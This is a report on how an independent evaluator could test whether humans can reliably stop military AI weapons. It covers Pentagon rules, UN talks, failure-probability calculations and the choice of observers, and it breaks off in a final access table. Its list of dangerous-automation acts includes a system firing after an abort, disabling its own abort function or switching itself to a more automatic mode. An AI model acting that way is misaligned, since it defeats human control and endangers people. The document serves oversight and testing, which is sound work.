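# Independent testing of human override in military AI: can reliability be demonstrated?

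## What a human override is and who asks for proof that it works

Human override is a person's ability to stop a machine that is acting, or about to act, on its own. In the military, the machine may be a missile battery, an armed drone or a program that proposes targets, and the governments that field such systems say that humans can stop them. An independent test of that claim requires an evaluator who did not build or buy the system and does not command it. The evaluator has operators order the system to stop many times under controlled conditions, records how often it does, and checks whether it ever fires without permission.

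An override command is a human order that stops, vetoes, recalls or deactivates a system that is acting or about to act. In a hypothetical but realistic case, a surface-to-air missile battery guards an airfield in an automatic mode, firing on any radar track that its software classifies as an incoming missile unless the operator objects. A friendly aircraft returns with a broken transponder, the radio device that identifies it, and the software classifies it as hostile. The operator notices that the track follows the usual return corridor and gives an override command by pressing the control that cancels the engagement.

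What should happen next depends on whether the launcher has fired. If it has not, it should hold fire on that track. If an interceptor is already in the air, the battery should send it a destruct signal or steer it away, preferably not over a town. The system's safe state is the condition it must reach after an override, and somebody has to define it in advance for each phase of the mission. A complete shutdown is often a poor choice. If real missiles were arriving behind the friendly aircraft, it would spare the aircraft but leave the airfield undefended.

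Dangerous automation is a consequential act, such as firing, that a system takes without the authorisation it needs or after an order to stop. If the battery launches two seconds after the operator cancels, that is dangerous automation. A launch two seconds before the cancellation may also destroy the aircraft by mistake, but it is not dangerous automation, because the commander authorised it by switching on the automatic mode. When a launch follows the order, the evaluator has to look for the fault in the path between the operator's control and the launcher. For an earlier launch, the evaluator has to check the classification software, the display, and the time that the designers left for a human to react.

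### Degrees of supervision

The work that an override has to do depends on what the system does when the human does nothing.

Some systems wait for approval before they fire, which many writers call having a human "in the loop". The clearest example is a remotely operated drone, which may leave targeting and the use of force entirely to its operator, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026). If the operator does nothing, the system does not fire. An override still matters between approval and impact, because the operator may learn something new and want to withdraw consent. That interval can be long if the munition can circle for twenty minutes. In such a system, any shot fired without approval counts as dangerous automation.

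Other systems act unless a person vetoes them, with the human "on the loop". The airfield battery works this way in its automatic mode. The override therefore depends on the operator noticing the error and acting within the decision window, the time between the first sign of a problem and the moment the act can no longer be stopped. Against a fast missile, that window may be seconds.

When a system runs without supervision, either nobody is watching who could veto its actions or there is no working link to send the veto. Anews notes that the person who launched it may not know precisely which target it will strike, or when and where. People can then override it only by recalling or deactivating it, if a radio link exists, and most of the control has to come from limits they set beforehand. In a report on human–machine interfaces, the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, UNIDIR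 (2022), says an autonomous weapon can be controlled through its parameters, the environment in which it is used, and human–machine interaction during use. Override is part of that interaction, so when the interaction fails, only the parameters and the environment remain as means of control.

One weapon can pass through all these conditions in an afternoon. A crew may approve each shot when there are few threats, switch to automatic fire when twenty missiles arrive together, and lose contact with the launcher when the enemy jams the link. A claim that a human can stop the system is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the mode, and an evaluator who tests only the mode in which the crew approves each shot leaves out the harder cases.

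Overriding software that only makes recommendations means rejecting a recommendation or, once it has become an order, recalling the order before a crew carries it out. Automation would be dangerous here if a recommendation became an order without a human step in between, for instance because a second program forwarded it. *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards*, by the Indian news agency IANS, relays a Washington Post report that the US military used a chatbot made by the company Anthropic to help identify nearly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of its war with Iran, an average of about one every 90 seconds. The figure does not show how many people reviewed the targets or for how long, so it does not prove that the review was meaningless. But the pace shows why a formal power to reject targets is weak evidence that anyone could use it.

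### What the Pentagon requires

The most detailed public rule is the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), which requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not generally require a human to approve each shot, and "appropriate" leaves room for all the modes above. It is more specific about stopping a weapon. The interface must give trained operators clear procedures to activate and deactivate system functions, and it must show them the system's status. A weapon that cannot complete an engagement within the time, area and other limits that its commander intended must end the engagement or get further operator input before continuing. The requirement to end an engagement applies even when no operator has given an order, so a test of the override control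 alone would not cover it.

The directive also incorporates the department's ethical principles for AI, which the Secretary of Defense adopted in February 2020. One of them, "governable", commits the department to build AI capabilities with "the ability to disengage or deactivate deployed systems that demonstrate unintended behavior". This principle applies more widely than the directive, to AI capabilities in general. The directive excludes unarmed platforms, cyber capabilities and anything that is not a weapon system, so a stand-alone program that recommends targets seems to fall outside it.

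Most autonomous weapons need the approval of senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. An exemption relevant to the airfield battery covers operator-supervised systems that defend an installation or a crewed platform against sudden or massed attack and that engage objects rather than people. These systems still have to go through testing, verification and the ordinary approvals. The tests are more important for them because they skip the senior review and their operators have the least time to intervene.

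In June 2026, President Trump signed a national security memorandum that ordered an update to the directive within 90 days, according to *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (谭, 2026), a dispatch from the Chinese news agency Xinhua that also relays the Washington Post. That deadline passed by the end of September. Xinhua and IANS both report that the Pentagon had not released a new version by late September, and neither mentions any change to the governable principle. An evaluator who works from the 2023 text should check it against whatever replaces it.

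### The talks in Geneva

Outside the Pentagon, the main forum is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty restricting arms such as mines and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one can block a text. From 2024 to 2026, a Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS) drafted elements of a possible agreement on weapons that identify, select and engage targets without human intervention in those tasks.

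The 18 December 2025 draft of the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) stated that "context-appropriate human judgement and control" was needed to keep the use and effects of these weapons lawful. Under the draft, states should ensure that the weapons cannot significantly change their own mission parameters without human intervention. States should also carry out testing and evaluation, "including realistic simulations of their use in operational environments". They should ensure that somebody can deactivate the weapons in good time "and/or" that the weapons have a mechanism that automatically destroys, switches off or neutralises them.

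The "and/or" weakens the clause, because a munition set to self-destruct after an hour would satisfy it even though no human could stop the munition in the meantime.

The group adopted its final report on 4 September 2026; the UN's disarmament office, UNODA, lists it as document CCW/GGE.1/2026/3. Its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, presented it a week later to the committee that prepared the treaty's review conference. In the automatic transcript of that meeting, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, he describes a requirement of control and human judgment, measures to reduce risk at various stages of a weapon's life, and a requirement that people can understand the weapon's use and expected effects. In an earlier session, which the United Nations also transcribed, he said that the report characterises these weapons by what they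 can do, whatever their designers intended. On that reading, a battery with an automatic mode could still fit the description even if its crew usually approves each shot.

Other language disappeared in the last two days. On 3 September, Armenia's delegate welcomed the revised draft's safeguards on reliability, as the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) records. The adopted version has no references to predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026). The campaign group blames states including Russia and the United States. IANS, citing the Washington Post's unnamed sources, reports that these two delegations also struck out a human review of AI-identified targets before an attack. In another United Nations transcript, Australia's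 delegate pointed out that the contested terms have separate technical meanings and supported a qualifier such as "adequately", which would have kept the terms in the text. Their deletion removed the most obvious place to add a demand for proof.

France's delegate told the preparatory meeting that the technical characteristics of tests and evaluations were among the missing elements. Neither the chair's presentation nor Human Rights Watch's account mentions deactivation, so the December clause needs to be checked against the adopted report before it is cited as agreed language. Before the adoption, Türkiye's delegate said the text should not be read as requiring constant direct human control or the sharing of source code and training data.

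The review conference ended in Geneva early on 21 November 2026. The parties agreed to spend two years developing an instrument, without deciding whether it will be binding. The conference president, Julien Thöni, explained in Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* that some delegations objected to the word "negotiate", so the conference settled on "develop". According to Anews, the expert group may recommend a legal form, including a binding protocol.

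Al-Monitor (2026) reported in March that Russia and the United States both oppose a binding treaty and argue that existing law is enough, but they want different things from the talks. Russia accepts that human control is important and told the preparatory meeting that each state should choose its own forms and methods of control. If each did so, an outside evaluator would have no common standard to test against. The American delegate asked for more work on how existing humanitarian law applies and for voluntary exchanges about national practice. Such exchanges could reveal test methods, though no state would have to share an unfavourable result.

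Counts of the states that want binding rules vary with the date and the question. Human Rights Watch counted 76 in favour of negotiations in September. The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) puts the number that pressed for a treaty in November at nearly 100, and RBC-Ukraine's *Росія не зняла заперечень*, relaying the Guardian, puts it at more than 100. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted a treaty within a year. The same account lists France among the governments that preferred a non-binding agreement, although France's delegate had said in September that a negotiating mandate was possible.

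The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of armed conflict, wants a treaty that prohibits unpredictable autonomous weapons and restricts the rest. In a working paper for the September session, the ICRC (2026) also proposed a ban on systems that target people directly. The ban on unpredictable weapons would be harder to test for, because someone would have to show that a weapon's behaviour falls within known limits before anyone could call it lawful.

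### Having an override and showing that it is reliable

The airfield battery's override consists of a cancel control on the console, a data link to the launcher, and code that blocks the launch when the signal arrives. An inspector can confirm that these exist without firing anything. Together they provide roughly what the governable principle calls for, an ability to disengage or deactivate.

A demonstration also shows that the parts worked together once. The launcher held fire when the crew knew that the test was coming, the link was clear, and one track was on the screen. That rules out a disconnected control but little else. An override that fails one time in ten will still pass a single demonstration nine times in ten.

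An evaluator of reliability wants to know how likely the override is to fail when somebody needs it, known as a failure on demand, across the whole range of conditions in which the battery will operate. The answer covers the full override chain, from the operator noticing a problem to the system reaching its safe state. Even with a perfect cancel circuit, the override can fail because the operator is following nineteen other tracks or because jamming delays the signal by three seconds. Repeating tests under one set of easy conditions cannot establish reliability, because a hundred successes on a clear link provide almost no evidence about performance on a jammed one.

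The American directive comes closest to requiring this. It requires verification and realistic testing that give "sufficient confidence" that weapons function as anticipated against adaptive adversaries and are robust enough to minimise the probability and consequences of failures. It doesn't quantify that confidence. It lists minimum thresholds of risk and reliability among the research and development priorities that a Pentagon under secretary must oversee, so in 2023 the department still treated the thresholds as something to be worked out.

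## Stating the requirement so that a test can fail it

The sentence "a human can override the system" has no time limit or failure rate, so almost no trial result can contradict it. If the operator cancels and the launcher fires anyway, the manufacturer can reply that the override usually works, or that this order came too late. An evaluator needs a specific claim, and everyone needs to agree before the trial which results would count against it.

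Written engineering requirements can be just as loose. *A Taxonomy of Human-Robot Teamwork Requirements* (2026) gives a typical example: the system "shall provide the operator the capability to override the automation". A button that takes a minute to work, or works half the time, would satisfy that. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (2026) proposes a score of 0 if the operator has no way to abort, 0.5 if the abort depends on a channel that may be unavailable in operation, and 1 if a designated operator can abort at any time. The score measures availability, so an abort button that is always available but fails one time in ten still scores 1.

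*SecODD* (2026), which deals with automated defence of computer networks, comes closer. It defines human oversight as the probability that a qualified person overrides the system within a set time, given what the system is doing at that moment. The probability can therefore differ between a mode where the software only advises and one where it acts first and people review afterwards. But *SecODD* estimates it from acknowledgement logs, the availability of the override channel and attestations that staff were on call. These records can show that somebody was on duty and had a working channel, but an evaluator testing a weapon also has to see the weapon stop.

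For the airfield battery, an invented but testable claim might read:

> The system runs software version 4.2 in automatic mode, with a trained operator, up to twenty tracks on the screen and jamming up to a stated strength. When the software classifies a friendly aircraft as hostile under these conditions, the operator cancels the engagement and the launcher holds fire on that track within 20 seconds of the first sign of the error. Testing must show, at 95% confidence, that this fails on fewer than 1 in 100 occasions.

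The claim starts with the software's error because starting with "when the operator presses cancel" would leave out every case in which the operator missed the problem.

The version number matters because suppliers change their products after the sale. In *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI*, Wei and Shu (2026) point out that an update to a commercial model can alter its recommendations and its pattern of errors. They want armed forces to control when updates are installed and to be able to reverse them. A test result covers only the version the evaluator tested, so anyone who wants to apply it to version 4.3 has to argue that the changes don't affect the override.

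The operating conditions also limit the claim. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) describes a test specification for AI agents at financial firms that includes the scenario, the permitted and forbidden actions, the passing criteria and the exact boundaries of the claimed performance. For the battery, the stated strength of jamming is one such boundary.

The command needs the same precision, because cancelling one engagement, ordering a general ceasefire and recalling a drone may use different controls and code.

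The 1 in 100 in the claim refers to the battery's true failure rate, which nobody can observe directly. The 95% describes how strict the test is. A battery that really failed 1 time in 100 would pass it by luck no more than 5 times in 100. Together, the two figures determine how many trials the evaluator has to run.

The Department of Defense's directive on autonomous weapons supplies neither figure. Paul Scharre (2023), of the Center for a New American Security, noted that its wording had changed from "ensure" to "provide sufficient confidence", which he called softer. He is right, but the new wording is also closer to what testing can deliver, because no finite number of trials can ensure reliability. The directive assigns the missing work to the under secretary for research and engineering, who is to collaborate with the department's chief AI officer on "concrete, testable requirements"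 for the ethical principles, including "governable".

### A safe state for each phase

The Department of Defense's *UxS Precepts 2021* (2021), a safety guide for unmanned systems, defines a safe state as one that poses an acceptable level of risk for the operating mode and environment. By that definition, being armed can be a safe state for a weapon engaging a target but not for one in a depot.

For a vehicle parked on level ground, the safe state is power off and brakes locked. On a slope, cutting the power without locking the brakes could be worse than doing nothing. One of the guide's examples is a ground vehicle that loses communications and keeps rolling downhill into people or other vehicles. An aircraft that cuts its engine will crash, so its safe state might be to circle, fly to a set waypoint or land, depending on its fuel and what lies below.

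At some point in a missile's flight, it is too late even to change its course or send a destruct signal like those test ranges send through flight termination systems. The claim has to state that point and cover only overrides attempted before it.

The guide also describes an unmanned boat whose steering cable snapped. The boat detected the failure and switched to its preset safe state, which left it spinning until it ran out of fuel. It would have passed a test that checked only whether it reached that state. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), which is about AI models that build and test software, explains that a test judges a product against a stated property, so it cannot detect that the specification itself permits the harm or omits the case. Only the owner of the requirement can decide whether it does. For a weapon, the evaluator should therefore get the armed force to approve the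 list of safe states for each phase before the trials begin.

### The override chain

Eight things have to happen in order between the first sign of trouble and a verified safe state. The times below are invented for the airfield battery and add up to 12 seconds.

| Step | What has to happen | A typical failure | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | The operator sees that something is wrong | The operator is watching another track | 5.0 |
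| Decide | The operator concludes that the system should stop | The operator trusts the software's label over the flight path | 4.0 |
| Enter | The operator gives the command at the console | The operator selects the neighbouring track | 1.0 |
| Transmit | The link carries the command to the launcher | Jamming blocks or delays the signal | 0.3 |
| Authenticate | The launcher checks who sent the command | An expired key makes a genuine order look false | 0.2 |
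| Accept | The software checks that the command is valid in its current state | The software rejects the command because the launch sequence has begun | 0.2 |
| Act | The hardware blocks the launch | A relay sticks and the firing circuit stays live | 0.8 |
| Confirm | The operator sees that the launcher is safe | The screen shows "held" while the launcher is still about to fire | 0.5 |

Some of these failures come from other safety measures. The guide gives the example of an abort switch that requires two actions in a fixed order, which prevents accidental use but takes longer under pressure. It also recommends that systems obey valid commands only from an authorised controller. If that check is too strict, the launcher will refuse genuine orders, but if it is too loose, an enemy could switch the battery off. The evaluator has to try both genuine and forged commands to detect either error.

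Acceptance involves a similar conflict. Under the guide, a system should reject any command that is not valid for its current state, and the display should immediately show the operator that it was rejected. This sensibly blocks an order to fire during maintenance, but it can also block an abort, with fatal results, if the designers forgot to make that command valid during the last second of the launch sequence. The guide recommends keeping the abort function separate from the AI software, possibly with its own command pathway, so that a single fault does not disable both.

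Confirmation comes after the physical stop, but the guide treats a system as unsafe until somebody can verify its state. A false confirmation is worse than none, because the operator will turn to the next track while the launcher can still fire.

### A worked example

Every number in this example is invented. The battery will launch 20 seconds after the first sign of the error. The steps take 12 seconds, so the operator appears to have 8 seconds to spare.

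Twelve seconds is only a typical time, though. Suppose that the operator notices, decides and enters the command in time on 95 occasions out of 100, a probability of 0.95. Given that, the link delivers the command in time with probability 0.99. If the command arrives, the software authenticates and accepts it with probability 0.999, and the actuator, the hardware that blocks the launch, then works with probability 0.9999. The probability that the battery holds fire is

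0.95 × 0.99 × 0.999 × 0.9999 ≈ 0.939

The override fails in about 6 of every 100 attempts, which is six times the limit in the claim above. The product of the four factors covers only whether the battery held fire, not whether the stop was confirmed. An evaluator who wants to count an unconfirmed stop as a failure has to add a fifth factor.

The override can be no more reliable than its weakest step, the operator, because a product of probabilities can never exceed its smallest factor. Even if the link, software and actuator were perfect, the override would work only 95% of the time. Halving the operator's misses would raise the total from 0.939 to 0.964, while a perfect actuator would add only about 0.0001. To meet a limit of 1 failure in 100, the designers would have to give the operator more time, a clearer display or fewer tracks.

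A supplier could describe the same battery much more favourably. Measured from the moment the operator presses cancel, the override takes 1.5 seconds and works 98.9% of the time. Both figures are correct, but they cover only the machine's part of the chain. A test report should therefore give both the time from the first sign of the error and the time from the command.

The probabilities can be multiplied even if the steps are not independent, because each one already assumes that the earlier steps succeeded. But all four must be measured under the same conditions. Jamming might lower the link's probability to 0.80 and, by cluttering the screen, the operator's to 0.85, which would bring the total to about 0.68. If the evaluator measured the link with jamming and the operator without it, the product would not give the override's reliability under either condition.

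### The second claim: no dangerous automation

A battery could obey every cancel order and still fire when nobody has ordered it to. The requirement therefore needs a separate claim that the system has no dangerous automation.

*Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (Firlej and Taeihagh, 2020) draws on the 2012 version of the Pentagon directive to distinguish direct control, such as whether an operator can override the machine, from indirect control, the trust people can place in the machine's performance. The override claim concerns direct control. The second claim depends largely on indirect control, because the dangerous act may come when no operator can intervene.

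The two claims overlap. Of the 6 failures per 100 in the example, about 5 occur because the operator gives no order in time. These are failed overrides but not dangerous automation, since the commander has authorised automatic fire. In roughly 1 case per 100, the operator cancels in time and the battery launches anyway, which counts against both claims.

They also need different units. An evaluator can count override failures per demand. A launch that nobody asked for has no demand to count against, so its natural measure is a rate per hour of operation or per mission. The evaluator can never prove that the rate is zero, but a single observed act is enough to refute a claim that such acts do not occur. Any of the following would do it:

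- The system fires without approval in a mode that requires approval.
- It fires after an operator has given an abort order.
- It stops as ordered, then resumes without a new authorisation.
- It fires outside the area, period or class of targets that the commander set.
- It fires on an approval that has expired.
- It loses contact and engages a target that no human had selected.
- It carries out an order to fire from somebody without authority.
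- It switches itself to a more automatic mode or disables its abort function.
- It passes a recommendation on as an order without the required human step.

The Department of Defense's safety guide supports several of these entries. It says approvals of targets should expire after a time that suits the mission, and a weapon that unexpectedly loses communications should not choose new targets. In one of its cases, a drone receives an order to fire just before its link fails. When contact returns, the drone and its weapons should default to a planned or expected state. The requirement has to specify whether the old order to fire still stands in that state.

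Any such list will be incomplete, and a test that checks only for listed acts will not detect the others. The evaluator can add a final rule that counts every consequential act against the system unless the records trace it to a valid authorisation.

The requirement also has to specify whether an abort counts from when the operator presses cancel or from when the signal reaches the launcher. If the launcher fires a tenth of a second after the press, the signal may not have arrived yet. Counting from the press is stricter, and it prevents a designer from using a slow link as an excuse for a failed abort. Recording both times lets the evaluator tell a slow link from software that fired after receiving the signal.

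### How much failure to tolerate

Industry already has a scale for functions that have to work when something goes wrong, such as the emergency shutdown of a chemical plant. IEC 61508, the international standard for electronic safety systems, defines four safety integrity levels. According to a manual from the equipment maker Pepperl+Fuchs, these allow at most 1 dangerous failure per 10 demands at level 1, 1 per 100 at level 2, 1 per 1,000 at level 3 and 1 per 10,000 at level 4. These figures apply to functions needed no more than once a year. For functions needed more often, the standard uses failures per hour.

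The level depends on how often people need the function and how often they will accept an accident, as the electronics company Omron explains in *Does The Mode Of Operation Affect How The Safety Integrity Level Is Determined?* Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the battery misclassifies a friendly aircraft once every two years, and that the air force will accept one loss in 1,000 years. The override can fail on at most 1 demand in 500, which is within level 2. The override in the worked example fails about thirty times as often.

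If a war began and the battery misclassified ten friendly aircraft a month, the override could fail only once in 120,000 demands without exceeding the same accident rate. That is beyond level 4, and the on-demand table no longer applies. The required reliability therefore depends on how often the classification software makes mistakes, which is hard to know before the battery meets a new enemy. The air force could instead accept more losses in wartime, but that is a decision for the government and its commanders, and the evaluator should insist that they write it down.

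The standard also offers little help with the weakest step. A note in the draft of the next edition, BSI's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems*, says that a person can form part of a safety system but that the document does not consider human factors in detail. A buyer therefore learns almost nothing from an actuator's level 3 rating about whether the operator will notice the wrong track.

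The draft sorts AI software into three technology classes. It applies in full to class I, roughly the software that existing safety methods can handle, and to class II only together with a separate specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440. For class III, it allows the levels only for the hardware that runs the software. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected date for the new edition. The ISO/IEC specification was also unfinished in April 2026, when the comment period on its third part closed. This is another reason to keep AI out of the abort path, where conventional code can use the existing levels even if the classification software cannot.

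Saltini and Pan (2024), in *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, instead propose that states with nuclear weapons adopt a numerical limit on accidental launches, for instance a probability below 1 in 10,000,000 per year. They take the idea from civil nuclear power. By 1986, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission had set a benchmark of less than one large radioactive release per 1,000,000 years of reactor operation. Such a rule sets the result and leaves the method open. The Commission's example is a parachute that must open above 5,000 feet, whether by a rip-cord or an automatic device. Saltini and Pan want states to have the same freedom with military systems, because states will build AI into them in different ways and a promise to keep a human in the loop doesn't guarantee any particular level of safety.

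To compare a design with the limit, analysts draw an event tree, which works much like the override chain. Saltini and Pan's example begins with an AI system that produces false data about an attack. Redundant systems may correct the data, or operators may check them against the original warning source. If both safeguards fail, the data lead to a recommendation to strike. Suppose false data appear once a year, the redundant systems miss 1 case in 100, and the operators miss 1 in 20. A false recommendation would arise about once in 2,000 years. To meet the limit, later safeguards would have to stop all but 1 in 5,000 of those recommendations. Analysts repeat the calculation for every other event that could start such a sequence and add up the results.

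One objection is that nobody can verify such numbers for AI. No test lasts ten million years, so the total has to be calculated from estimates for each branch. Those estimates are doubtful for AI because its errors are hard to predict and can change with an update. A single cause, such as a convincing false picture, may also make the software and the operator fail together. Saltini and Pan acknowledge much of this. They write that the method handles human and organisational factors poorly, that the US regulator therefore still requires layers of redundant safeguards, and that states may find it impossible to quantify the risk of AI in nuclear command with confidence. They argue that the attempt would still be worthwhile because it would show how little a promise of human control guarantees on its own.

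That reply may persuade a government to commission the analysis, but it doesn't help an evaluator who has to pass or fail a particular system. A better defence of numerical limits is that evaluators can use them to reject a bad system long before they could certify a good one. If an override is allowed to fail only once in 1,000 demands and it fails twice in the first twenty trials, the chance that a compliant system would do so badly is about 1 in 5,000. Showing that an override meets that limit takes far more trials, though still a feasible number for some systems. For a limit of 1 in 10,000,000 per year, trials can only test individual branches of the tree, and the total probability of failure will always depend on the analysts' assumptions about how those branches fail together.

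## Choosing the observers and what they may inspect

Once everyone has agreed on the requirement for the airfield battery, observers have to watch the trials and report the results. The air force's own testers can see almost everything, but a foreign government has little reason to believe them. Foreign inspectors would be more credible abroad, but the air force would show them much less.

The observer could come from the military's own test organisations, another body of the same state, an ally, an adversary or an international inspectorate. The United States has published the most about the first option, including the effects of a government shrinking its own test office.

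### The military's own testers

Operational testers try out equipment with ordinary crews in conditions close to combat. In the United States, the Army, Navy and Air Force each have an agency for this, separate from the office that buys the weapon. But the agency and the buyer belong to the same service, which plans, funds and carries out its own operational tests under the Department of Defense's *DoD Instruction 5000.98* (2024).

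A Pentagon office, the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), oversees the most important of these tests and reports on them independently to the defense secretary and Congress. Congress created it in 1983, after M16 rifles had malfunctioned in Vietnam and the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun had failed its tests, according to a letter from two Democratic lawmakers to the secretary (Office of Senator Warren, 2026). DOT&E comes close to being an independent evaluator because it neither builds nor buys weapons, but the military services run the trials and the secretary controls DOT&E's staff.

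The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), in force since 9 December 2024, sets out the detailed rules for AI. Under the manual, developers train a model on one set of data, tune it on a second and share a third with the testers. The testers withhold a fourth set, which has no examples in common with the others and should include unfamiliar conditions and erroneous inputs. A developer who knew these examples could tune the model to pass. For the battery, the testers might withhold radar tracks of friendly aircraft with broken transponders, and they could keep the timing of the override trials secret for the same reason.

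The manual also gives testers more access than any outsider is likely to get. The program manager, who runs the purchase, must make the training data, technical specifications and trained models available. Testers are supposed to secure other access through the purchase contract, including to the developer's computing environment and version-tracking network. If the contract leaves this out, the evaluator may have to ask the company to grant it voluntarily.

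The manual requires testers to evaluate whether users can recognise unexpected behaviour and react in time to prevent harm, and whether the system meets the "governable" principle. It sets no minimum success rate for either, so the evaluator still needs a requirement like the one for the battery.

The manual concentrates on supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, so it probably covers the battery's classification software. Until test procedures mature, it excludes reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, as well as generative AI and "other advanced types of AI". It therefore doesn't cover a chatbot that proposes targets. The general instruction on operational testing can still apply to such a chatbot, but the manual's special rules on access to models and withheld data do not.

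The manual still does not seem to cover generative AI. In July 2026, the Department of War's *DoW Manuals & Publications*, the official list under the department's new name, still listed it with its original date and no recorded change. According to Soldier Systems' *Department of War Redesignates CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026), the Pentagon's chief AI office became the Super Intelligence Office in November. The manual makes that office responsible for guidance on testable requirements, but renaming the office does not by itself change what the manual covers.

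### The cuts at the Pentagon's test office

On 27 May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered DOT&E to drop all work not required by law. He cut its authorised civilian positions from 126 to 30 and ended its contractor support within seven days, as Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reported. The number of positions had risen to 45 by September.

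The main evidence on the effects is *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal agencies for Congress. The staff breakdown in GAO's appendix adds up to 89 positions before the order, so the cut was either three quarters or two thirds, depending on the starting count. Staffing recovered unevenly, and by January 2026 the cyber team had 9 of its original 10 positions, while the air warfare team had 6 of 14 and the land warfare team had 5 of 19.

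DOT&E's oversight list fell from 265 programs in fiscal 2024 to 173 in 2025. Some programs had finished testing, merged or ended, so the cuts do not explain the whole drop. But the remaining staff told GAO they had to oversee more programs, sometimes in fields they did not know. Military Times mentions gaps in expertise in electronic warfare, which includes jamming. A tester without that expertise may jam the battery's link too weakly and pass an override that would fail in combat.

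DOT&E's staff also had trouble getting raw test data for about two months, after the contract stopped for the Institute for Defense Analyses, the outside organization that managed the data. They now have fewer secure rooms for work on classified programs. The order also abolished nearly all the senior civilian posts, and junior officials will find it harder to tell a general that a weapon failed. The senior posts had put the office "on more equal standing" with the military leaders of weapon programs, according to GAO findings quoted by the Office of Senator Warren.

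Hegseth expected the cuts to save $300 million a year and get weapons to troops sooner. "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk," he said of his wider reforms in November 2025. The argument has some merit, since soldiers can also die waiting for a weapon, and GAO agrees that the changes streamlined some processes. The trade-off is worse for overrides, because a fault that testers miss in the cancel control endangers the crew and anyone flying home. GAO found that the cuts made it more likely that such faults would go undocumented, but it did not identify a faulty weapon that had reached troops because of the cuts.

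Weapons that the services buy through a faster route, the middle tier of acquisition, get even less scrutiny. In February 2026, DOT&E oversaw 15 of roughly 110 such efforts, and its staff worried that the services could use the route to avoid operational tests. DOT&E might never review an AI-enabled weapon bought this way.

DOT&E presents the period as one of continuity, and its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) describes its evaluations as timely, rigorous and independent. Amy Henninger took office as director in March 2026, according to DOT&E, and by June the office was analysing its workload and staffing at Congress's request.

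Outsiders now have more trouble judging for themselves because DOT&E has removed all its public reports from its website (Terrill, 2026, *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns*). The Pentagon says it removed them because adversaries could use AI to assemble unclassified details into a map of American weaknesses, according to Lebanon24, an Arabic-language news site relaying the magazine Responsible Statecraft. The Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, has put copies online.

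The Pentagon's worry is reasonable for some override results. Publishing how much jamming blocks the cancel signal would help an enemy. But the office could publish whether the battery met its requirement and keep the jamming strength secret. If it publishes nothing, it can convince only people with clearance to read its verdict.

### Observers from outside the military

One advantage GAO has over DOT&E is that the defense secretary cannot cut GAO's staff. But GAO is an auditor. It examined DOT&E by reading documents and interviewing officials, and it could use the same methods to check whether the battery's trials followed their plan. To run the trials itself, it would need engineers, crews and a firing range. A civilian regulator with its own technical staff, like those that license nuclear reactors, would be better placed to run them.

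A national body also needs someone to act on its findings. GAO made 13 recommendations in a December 2025 report on weapons testing, and the Pentagon fully agreed with seven. By August 2026 it had carried out none of them, according to the Office of Senator Warren. The White House budget director told agencies in March 2026 that GAO's views are "not binding" (Noury, 2026, *Pentagon failed to assess impact of cuts to civilian workforce, watchdog finds*). GAO can still persuade Congress, which controls funding. Its influence on the public depends partly on the Pentagon, which blocked publication of a GAO report on the F-35 fighter by restricting the information in it, according to Lebanon24.

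An ally has a different reason to be strict, because the battery could shoot down its pilots if their aircraft share the airfield. It could ask to bring its own crews and aircraft to the trials, and it might see logs and technical data under a security agreement. It is less likely to get the code, because allies also compete for arms exports. An ally that buys the battery becomes less independent, since a bad result would then embarrass its own defence ministry. A favourable finding would help convince other members of the alliance but would do very little to convince a rival.

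A rival's inspectors have no reason to overstate the battery's reliability, so almost everyone would believe them if they reported that the override worked, but the owner could accuse them of lying if they reported that it failed. They would also be looking for weaknesses. An inspector who learned how the launcher authenticates a cancel order might help his own side forge one and switch the battery off during an attack. An international inspectorate would reduce the suspicion of bias, but its inspectors would still come from particular countries.

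The precedents for this kind of access are not encouraging. New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear warheads, expired in February 2026. In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026) point out that the treaty banning biological weapons still has no formal verification system after decades of negotiation. They blame the number of governments and companies involved, the spread of research capabilities, and the use of the same research for peaceful and military purposes. They expect military AI to be harder still to verify, because software is intangible and changes quickly.

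A government can use more than one group of observers. Its own testers could have full access to the battery while allied or neutral observers watched the same trials from outside and timed them with their own clocks. The outside observers could not check the secret part of the report, but they would notice if the published score differed from their own count.

### What each level of access can support

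An observer's conclusions depend on how much of the system they can inspect. The table shows this for the battery. Each level of access includes the ones above it.

| Access | What the observer gets | What it can support | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | The operator's order, the launcher's visible behaviour and the observer's own clock | In the trials, the battery held fire in time on a given share of occasions | The cause of a failure |
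| Outputs with logs | The software's record of commands, modes and approvals | A failure arose at a particular step, and each shot traces to an approval | Events that the software omitted or recorded wrongly |
| Internal signals | Readings from the observer's probes on the data link and firing circuit | The circuit was really dead, and each step took the stated time | Conditions that no trial produced |
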